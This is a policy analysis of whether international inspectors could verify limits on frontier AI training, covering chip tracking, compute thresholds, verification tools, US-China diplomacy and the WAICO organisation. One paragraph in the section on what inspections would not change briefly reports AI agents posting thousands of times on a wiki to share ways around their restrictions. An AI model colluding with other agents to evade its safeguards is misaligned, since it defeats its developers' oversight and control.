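In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that inspectors could not check AI development as they check nuclear material. A country can't make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that routine inspections can detect. AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", they write, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. They would prefer a body like the UN's climate panel, or product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

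The critics overstate how well nuclear inspections work. Iraq, Syria and Iran all hid nuclear work from inspectors despite those traces. The critics also concede that training AI can take supercomputers, and the designers begin their reply there. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Besides the bottlenecks at ASML and TSMC that Brundage pointed out, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to track every new AI chip or, in the worst case, for governments to stop production.

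Afina and Lewis's argument is stronger for finished models. Unlike plutonium, a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can be copied almost for free by anyone who has them. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. If such a model were already circulating, they write, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how companies train it, which would be much more intrusive.

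More efficient algorithms are a slower but perhaps larger problem. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, does not shrink this way. If it shrank at the same rate, it would be about 100 grams after four years.

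Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimated that the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement's designers try to address this with the ban on research, but chip inspectors could do little to enforce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number that the agreement lets anyone keep in an unmonitored cluster.

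Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. He also expects a legal ban to cut frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most scientists and investors obey the law, though he calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years would become at least forty. The agreement therefore depends quite heavily on this guess.

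### Can inspectors count the chips?

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. An inspector could count the chips in a declared data centre with far less uncertainty than the plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

Undeclared chips are the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That gap would not prove that a secret project exists, just as missing plutonium does not prove a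 theft. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the gap, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

Smuggling makes accounts of AI chips less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that traders have smuggled between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite American export controls.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites. These are easy to find in satellite images. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible from outside. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts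 but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, but the result is plausible.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. If somebody is, they can't rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Their figure of 10,000 depends on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, it is more than 600 times the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues want to enforce.

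Governments would have to close that gap with sales records, interviews and informers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to spot rogue data centres. That should work for chips made after an agreement starts. For the millions already sold, an agency would depend on owners and governments to declare them honestly, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

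The number of large sites looks manageable for inspectors. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The true number is probably higher, but the IAEA already works at more than 1,300 sites. If an agency also had to cover smaller sites, down to those with the computing power of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, the same estimate suggests a total of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres.

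The count would become even less reliable if developers learned to train one large model efficiently across many small sites, because inspectors could infer much less from the size of any single building. The agreement tries to deal with this by treating chips that work together over a network as one cluster and by banning research into distributed training methods.

### Can inspectors tell use from misuse?

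A laboratory can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and enrichment to 60 per cent is hard to explain as fuel for a power station. Testing an AI chip gives no comparable evidence of its purpose, because the same chip can run a chatbot for customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian researcher who expressed doubt in Lenta.ru that anyone could verify a ban, also pointed out that AI often has both civilian and military uses. This is a good objection to policing every use of AI, but the proposed inspections are only meant to detect large training runs.

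With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished model, which is called *inference*. Inspectors could therefore require slow network connections, which would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model. A change in training methods could make this requirement useless.

Running a trained model, known as inference, can now also be misuse. When Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models were good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence simply by being run. A year later, companies were using AI to build better AI. Even if an inspector confirms that a data centre is only running models, thousands of copies may be doing AI research there. To check, the agency would have to examine the models' output, which means either reading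 company secrets and customers' data or trusting software to do it.

Military data centres make inspection harder still. Kozyulin thinks the Pentagon's position will be important, because the American armed forces know how difficult fast-moving AI is to control. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on that, but these are also the sites where a secret project would be most likely.

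*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. Owners would install simple devices in their data centres to record evidence of what the chips do. A separate data centre, which both sides had examined and trusted, would analyse the evidence and report only whether the owner had kept the rules. Nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

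### Would they find out in time?

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, well before an inspector could arrive on 24 hours' notice. Visits therefore cannot catch a training run at a large site, so the designers want inspectors or instruments there all the time.

However, exceeding the limit need not be a disaster, even though it breaks the rules. The threshold is set low to leave time to respond. If danger begins only at 10^27 FLOP, where the plan Miotti co-wrote sets its ban, the same 100,000 chips would take about 117 days to reach it, and 10,000 chips would take more than three years. That is enough time for a complaint, an explanation and an inspection. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and better algorithms reduce the margin every year.

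A low threshold gives governments more warning, but it also requires them to find much smaller clusters, which is the task inspectors do worst. With a ban at 10^27, inspectors could concentrate on very large data centres, but they might discover a violation only when the model was nearly finished. Any threshold involves this trade-off, which explains much of the thousandfold gap between the proposals.

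Scher and colleagues concede that countries could break out quickly if they keep their chips. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end useful existing AI services.

### Which methods work today

Specialists broadly agree that people are the most readily available source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) need little new technology. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure signals such as electricity use. These technical methods have unsolved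 problems, and a determined government could probably get around current versions.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established | Intrusive |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Works above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Small sites look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, hidden chips | Nearly ready | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
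| Response times between chips and trusted servers | Roughly where a chip is | New | Doesn't show what the chip does |
| Network and power monitoring | Whether activity fits the declared work | Needs development | Unsolved technical problems |
| Security features in chips | Detailed records of activity | Two to five years for strong versions | Rivals may not trust the maker |

Whistleblowers deserve more attention than they usually get, because insiders exposed Iran's early nuclear work. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He is less optimistic about challenge inspections, because no government has ever used its right to demand one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

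*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some of these tools on chip exports before any treaty exists. The United States already wants to know whether exported chips have stayed with their buyers. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. Officials could use what they learn from these tests in a later international agreement.

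Harack and colleagues judge that in 2025 states could not verify rules on what data centres compute, but that they could after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. But they think detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

Serious work on tools for verifying AI development has barely begun. Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on the problem full-time and that funders had spent less than £15 million on it. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that develops these tools, and acknowledges that he has an interest in more funding. Even twice that sum would be small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a single leading AI system costs.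 In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

Some early trials are under way. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a system on one rack of Nvidia chips that copies network traffic and repeats some of the computing to check the owner's claims. Lucid Computing, a startup, lets a government-funded team attack its tools on another set of racks and publish the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording everything that enters or leaves a whole cluster, so that inspectors would not have to trust the processors inside. These experiments are sensible but small, since a rack holds a few dozen chips at most and a frontier data centre can hold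 100,000.

Delay makes inspection harder because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a given model. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, that amount will fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP would then have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 to cover models with the same abilities, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require permission.

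Inspectors could verify a shutdown of AI development much more easily than a limit on it. They can already confirm that a known data centre is switched off, because idle chips use little power and give off little heat. They can't yet reliably prove that running chips aren't being used for something forbidden. An agreement made before they can do so would have to stop a great deal of harmless work at the sites it covered, and it would still miss the sites that nobody had found.

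## Would the United States and China accept an agency with inspectors?

Neither government has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres, and neither looks likely to do so soon. President Trump rejects international control of AI outright. President Xi speaks of shared responsibility, but China lists national sovereignty among the basic principles of its AI policy. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, open a channel for warnings about accidents and adopt "minimum guardrails", which they did not define. An agency that left out either country would miss much of what it needed to inspect, because together they hold nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

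### The American position

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before his White House talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Prosecutors are a poor substitute for inspectors because they usually act after somebody has broken a law, while an inspector's job is to look before anything has gone wrong.

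Trump repeated the objection on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, but news agencies differ on whether he said "robust" or "globalist" regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation" and adding that "we won't allow that to happen". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, has him opposing "globalist" regulation. A government that objects only to globalist rules could still pass a tough law at home, which an international agency might later build on, but inspectors would have very little to check if the government opposed all robust rules.

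On either reading, the objection applies much more strongly to an IAEA-style agency than to WAICO. The United States has not signed WAICO's agreement, but WAICO has no inspectors or penalties, so it can hardly "control and stifle" American companies.

### The executives' accord

Trump has chosen self-regulation at home. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will then evaluate the auditor's reports.

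Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out, but the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Amodei was more cautious and said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

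The external auditor is the most useful part of the accord for anyone who wants international inspections, because the companies have accepted in principle that an outsider may examine their safety controls. But the auditor reports to the company's own directors, so Beijing has no more reason to rely on the findings than Washington would have to rely on a Chinese company's audit. Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a reason to expose one another, but none of the reported steps lets one company inspect another's systems.

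If Congress made the audits compulsory, they could supply the national records that an international agency would depend on.

### Chip controls

The United States already tries to find out who uses advanced AI chips abroad through its export controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026, citing CNN). According to Business Standard, data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence. Indonesia and Brazil signed WAICO's founding agreement in July.

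To comply, an operator in Jakarta has to know who is renting its machines, and American officials need some way to check the answer. An AI inspector would ask for much the same information. The United States asks this of other countries but doesn't offer any of them the same information about data centres in Virginia or Texas.

The controls also fail to stop some chips from reaching China. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign firms suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. An international register of chips would help American officials with this problem, but so far they have preferred controls that they run alone and can tighten without anyone's consent.

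### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December and discussed AI more each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the leaders with putting the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that they had held their first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had already discussed it in Geneva in May 2024.

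The Washington summit followed within days. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on superintelligence. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

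Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By mid-November officials had not told the public who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Like a telephone, it would let one side warn the other but would give neither a right to check what it hears.

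Secretary of State Marco Rubio kept expectations low before the third summit. He told reporters on 10 November, after a G7 meeting, that there had been conversations with China "at a technical level, but we don't have anything to announce on it". He said each side had heard the other's perspective and the matter was "still a work in progress". According to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), he also said that both governments would follow their own national interests. Governments also follow their national interests when they sign arms control agreements, so this does not rule one out.

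In Shenzhen nine days later, the leaders got slightly further. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific. He said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The agreement he described goes beyond the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

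Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Inspectors would be of little help in verifying it. They can count chips in a building, but no army will let a foreigner into its command post to see whether an officer or a program chose the target. The promise may still be worth having, because both armies have their own reasons to avoid starting a war through a software error.

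Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Chinese position

Xi speaks much more favorably about cooperation in public than Trump does. At the White House in September he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". In Shenzhen he urged them to coordinate on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet Trump had claimed in his September post that leaving AI exactly where it is was "China's position also". Roytburg observes that each leader benefits from his own version, since Xi appears responsible while Trump appears to have China's agreement. The phrase "human control" is vague enough to fit both versions because it states a goal without committing China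 to any particular way of proving it has met that goal.

China's 2025 action plan favours safety testing but sets no compute threshold, and China has supported UN discussions on an international AI institution since 2023. It might therefore accept some kind of agency, but not necessarily one with inspectors. Letting foreign officials enter Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with the plan's principle of sovereignty. The strongest evidence that China would not accept inspectors is WAICO, the AI organization China itself proposed, which has no power to inspect anyone.

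China has reasons to want some limits. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of experts at Stanford University, thinks Beijing fears that American firms will build powerful tools for cyberattacks, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. The contributor says this gives China "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication, but expects Beijing to keep promoting AI agents at home because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. China therefore has more reason to want inspectors in American laboratories than in its own.

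Chips would probably have to be part of any bargain. Roytburg reports that looser export controls were among Xi's top requests in September. Pakistan, which has signed WAICO's agreement, warned the UN Security Council that month against letting safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Beijing would see a limit on training runs as such an instrument if American chip controls stayed in place. The United States could offer chips in exchange for inspections, in a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, but the November rule moved away from such an exchange. Bessent says Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip that China may buy.

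Neither country is used to inspections on the scale an AI agency would need. As recognized nuclear powers, they do not have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither has faced one of its challenge inspections.

### The problem as a payoff table

Suppose each country can either hold back from training more dangerous models or race ahead. For each outcome, the table lists the American score first and the Chinese score second, with 0 as the worst score. The numbers are invented for illustration.

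| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, which gives each a payoff of 4. But a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. If Washington expects Beijing to race, it does better by racing too (2 instead of 0), and the same is true for Beijing. Both may then race and get 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and may each settle for a hare.

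Suppose Washington believes that China will actually hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Few officials in either country would put that much trust in an unchecked promise from the other.

Now add inspectors who catch a secret race in time with probability *d*. "In time" means that the honest country can resume its own work before it falls behind, so both end up with 2. Cheating then pays less, honesty costs less when the other side cheats, and the trust required falls to:

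***p* > 2(1 − *d*) ÷ (3 − *d*)**

Some officials may instead think that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. Raising the score for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the table into a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if mutual restraint is best | Trust needed if winning alone is best |
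|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 25% | 55% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 22% | 29% |

Even a three-in-four chance of catching a cheat would be enough to let two quite suspicious governments hold back. In the harder case, a country would rather win alone and will cheat unless it has at least a one-in-three chance of being caught, so inspections weaker than that achieve nothing. Inspectors must also catch the cheat in time, because finding a hidden data centre after the model is finished would not prevent the loss.

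### What inspectors would not change

Inspections protect an agreement against secret cheating, but they do little to stop a country from refusing to sign or from openly leaving later, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

Inspectors also can't persuade a government that racing is dangerous. If American officials expect to win and think the result will be safe, they might score a race at 5 and choose it even if inspectors could see every chip in China. Some of their statements suggest this view. Trump calls AI "almost completely good". Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". If officials believe this, they will see little to gain from stopping together, and the main obstacle to an agency will be disagreement about risk rather than the difficulty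 of verification.

Accidents might make the two countries more willing to hold back. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, describes how OpenAI's agents posted roughly 18,000 times on a defunct German software wiki, where they shared ways around their restrictions. Neither that episode nor the later Hugging Face breach involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. If some of the danger comes from a country's own laboratories, holding back has value even when its rival doesn't hold back. Raising the score for holding back alone from 0 to 1 reduces the trust each country needs in the other, without inspectors, from two-thirds to one-half. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can risk a pause.

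Inspections can also expose trade secrets and the locations of valuable targets. The table omits these risks, but both governments would weigh them against the benefits.

### Three routes to an agency

The United States and China could start with a bilateral deal. Only two governments would have to agree, and they are the two whose restraint matters most. They already have a dialogue and an incident channel to build on. Amodei's proposals to the Security Council sensibly start with narrow agreements, then move to mutual verification and then to a global alert system. The first two steps could begin between the two countries. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also begins with a council of the two.

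The case against such a deal is that it would depend heavily on two leaders and their other disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Either side could suspend inspections to gain an advantage in those disputes. The two countries would also need help from Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Other countries might reasonably suspect the two of agreeing to preserve their lead in AI.

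One route is for willing states to form a coalition that others join later. More than 20 governments have already backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, and Chesterman and Hall want willing states to start without waiting for the United States or China. This is the only route that neither country can block at the outset. A coalition could train inspectors, try out equipment in its own data centres and make tests a condition of selling AI in its markets. That condition could affect American and Chinese companies even if their governments didn't join.

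But it would reach only the products those companies wanted to sell there. The coalition's inspectors could not enter a laboratory in California or Beijing, and restraint by countries that are not racing would not change either rival's scores in the table. The coalition could end up like the 1997 treaty against landmines, which most countries joined but the United States, China and Russia never did. Trump's promise not to "allow" robust regulation also suggests that Washington might put pressure on coalition members, many of which need American chips.

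A treaty negotiated by all UN members would have the broadest support, and China says it prefers to negotiate at the UN. Developing countries would have a say from the start, which would address much of Pakistan's complaint. Guterres has already asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework with independent oversight.

It is also the route the United States dislikes most. Washington voted against the UN's scientific panel, which can only write reports, so it is very unlikely to accept UN inspectors under the present administration. Negotiators who need agreement among nearly 200 governments tend to weaken a text until nobody objects, and inspection would probably be among the first provisions they cut. If enforcement were left to the Security Council, both countries could veto any action against themselves.

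The bilateral route is the most promising of the three for getting inspectors to where the most advanced models are. In the meantime, a coalition could prepare the equipment and train the staff. The UN is better suited to extending an agreement to other countries once the two powers have accepted it. The United States and China could make a modest start with the incident channel by publishing a shared definition of an incident and letting each other's specialists examine the logs the next time one occurs.

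## How do WAICO and an IAEA-style agency differ in mandate and influence?

WAICO can offer its members training, software and a say in standards, but it has no known way to find out what an AI company is doing, which would be the purpose of an IAEA-style agency. Such an agency would also depend much more on which countries joined, because the companies it most needed to watch are in the United States and China.

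The table compares WAICO, the existing IAEA, and a proposed agency for AI. The last column mostly follows the draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency. No government has adopted this design, and negotiators would probably weaken it. WAICO's founders were still setting it up in November 2026. Comparing the two makes the proposed agency look better than it should, because its design has never been tested in practice.

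| | WAICO | IAEA | IAEA-style agency for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spread access to civilian AI and align standards | Promote nuclear technology and check that states do not divert material to weapons | Prevent or control very large training runs |
| Members needed for it to work | China and any group of willing states | Nuclear suppliers and states that might seek a bomb | The United States, China and the countries that supply advanced chips |
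| Access to information | What members volunteer | Declarations, cameras, seals, samples and satellite images | Chip registers, monitored data centres and informers |
| Power to inspect | None known | Declared material, with wider access under the Additional Protocol | Constant access to declared sites, and suspected sites within 24 hours |
| Response to breaches | Discussion in the Council | Report to the Security Council, loss of assistance and privileges | Closer monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and force as a last resort |
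| Benefits to members | Training, contacts with suppliers, open software | Nuclear medicine, energy and technical help | Confidence that rivals are keeping to the limits |
| Delegation | Low, as far as the known articles show | High, since staff inspect and report | High, since staff inspect and approve training runs |
| Pooling | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Majority or two-thirds vote on the Board | Majority vote on a council of 15 |

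### Members, information and votes

WAICO can do most of its work without the United States. For example, China can supply the teachers for a course for Kenyan officials, and the course is just as useful if no Americans attend. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries that signed in July cover nearly half the world's territory and population. That is generous, since they have about 40 per cent of the world's population, and China accounts for over two-fifths of their combined population. The signatories are still a large market for a shared standard.

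An agency with inspectors would gain much less from having this many members. It could have 150 members and still fail if one of the two leading countries stayed out.

The IAEA gets its information through constant routine work, and WAICO does nothing comparable. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show places that inspectors cannot enter.

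Voting rules matter more in an agency that can accuse a member of cheating. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, because the other members would not accept weighted voting. The draft AI agency would give the United States one vote out of 15 and no veto, on an issue it cares about far more than seabed minerals. The rival draft has a better chance because it gives each of the two powers a veto.

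WAICO's Council both sets policy and carries it out, an arrangement that *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* found in ten of 76 organizations. The Secretariat's freedom to act without waiting for the Council may matter more than the voting rule. In a survey that Forethought cites, people who work at international organizations thought that bodies with autonomous secretariats were better at solving problems and that bodies that decide by consensus were worse at it.

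### A dangerous model in a member state

Suppose an AI company in Kazakhstan secretly trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. The run takes about five weeks on 1,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared building. On the tenth day, an engineer finds that the unfinished model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus. Kazakhstan has signed WAICO's agreement, and in this example it also belongs to an IAEA-style agency.

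WAICO would probably learn about the model from the press, if at all, because its known articles give the engineer no one to report to. Another member could raise the matter in the Council, but the Council's plenary meets once a year. Unless its rules of procedure allow emergency sessions, the company would probably finish before the next meeting.

If the Council did meet, it could ask Kazakhstan for an explanation, set up a committee, or recommend that members not buy the company's products. With all 38 founders present, that would take 26 votes. The recommendation could hurt a company that wanted to sell to hospitals in Pakistan, and it would embarrass a government that hopes to host WAICO's regional office, but only Kazakhstan's government could stop the training.

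The IAEA-style agency could receive the engineer's report directly and compare it with chip sales records. Satellite images would help little with a site this small. If eight of the 15 council members vote for an inspection on day 12 and inspectors arrive on day 13, they will find the model a little over a third finished and the run just past the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors could count the chips, examine the records and establish that the company had broken the rules, but they could not switch the machines off if the government refused to help. Kazakhstan would have five days to explain itself, and the model would be only about half finished by the end of that period even if the company kept training. The council could demand that the country give up the chips or call for sanctions, but it would still have trouble finding out whether somebody had copied the unfinished model.

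Everything in this sequence depends on the engineer. Without an informer, the agency might know as little as WAICO.

The case gets harder if the company is in China. WAICO's other members would be reluctant to criticize the country that trains their officials. The agency's council could still vote for an inspection, but China could refuse to let inspectors in, as Iran has.

National regulators might not act either. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties could fail, discusses a proposal for independent national regulators that could halt training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. The essay objects that China's political system does not even aspire to regulatory independence. Beijing can stop a company without an independent regulator, but independence matters when the government itself wants the model, which could happen in Washington too.

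### Four kinds of influence

People who argue about WAICO's future influence often mean different things by "influence". WAICO could shape technical standards, improve poorer countries' access to AI, win votes at the UN or change what frontier developers do. Success at one of these would be weak evidence of success at another.

WAICO could influence standards without replacing existing forums. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO's members can promote China's approach in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that China's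 attempts to lead on governance would lack traction without impressive models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the Shanghai conference.

If that is right, WAICO's influence will be hard to separate from the appeal of cheap, capable software. A fair test would compare similar countries inside and outside the organization, such as Kenya and Nigeria. If both used Chinese models but only Kenya wrote WAICO's standards into its contracts, WAICO would deserve some credit. An IAEA-style agency's influence on standards would be easier to see, because governments would have to change their laws to apply its limits.

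WAICO has most to offer on access, though the amounts so far are small. Xi's 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about 27 a year for each of WAICO's other 37 founding members even if they received all of them. Blablová thinks the organization mostly looks like a container for work China was already doing with individual countries. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) expects China to use WAICO to expand its existing cooperation centres, including one with Laos and one in Shanghai for the BRICS countries.

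Attendance figures would therefore be weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be the computing time ministries received, the number of trainees still in public service two years later, and contributions from members other than China. The price of Chinese models also matters. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that Chinese developers earn little from open models because anyone can run them. If some developers cut back or start charging more, a health ministry that relies on their models could lose cheap updates.

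China already organizes support at the UN without WAICO, as Basu recounts. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development. The resolution is backed by a Group of Friends that China chairs with Zambia. The group includes 80 countries and UN entities, making it about twice the size of WAICO. WAICO could add a permanent staff to draft texts and keep members aligned.

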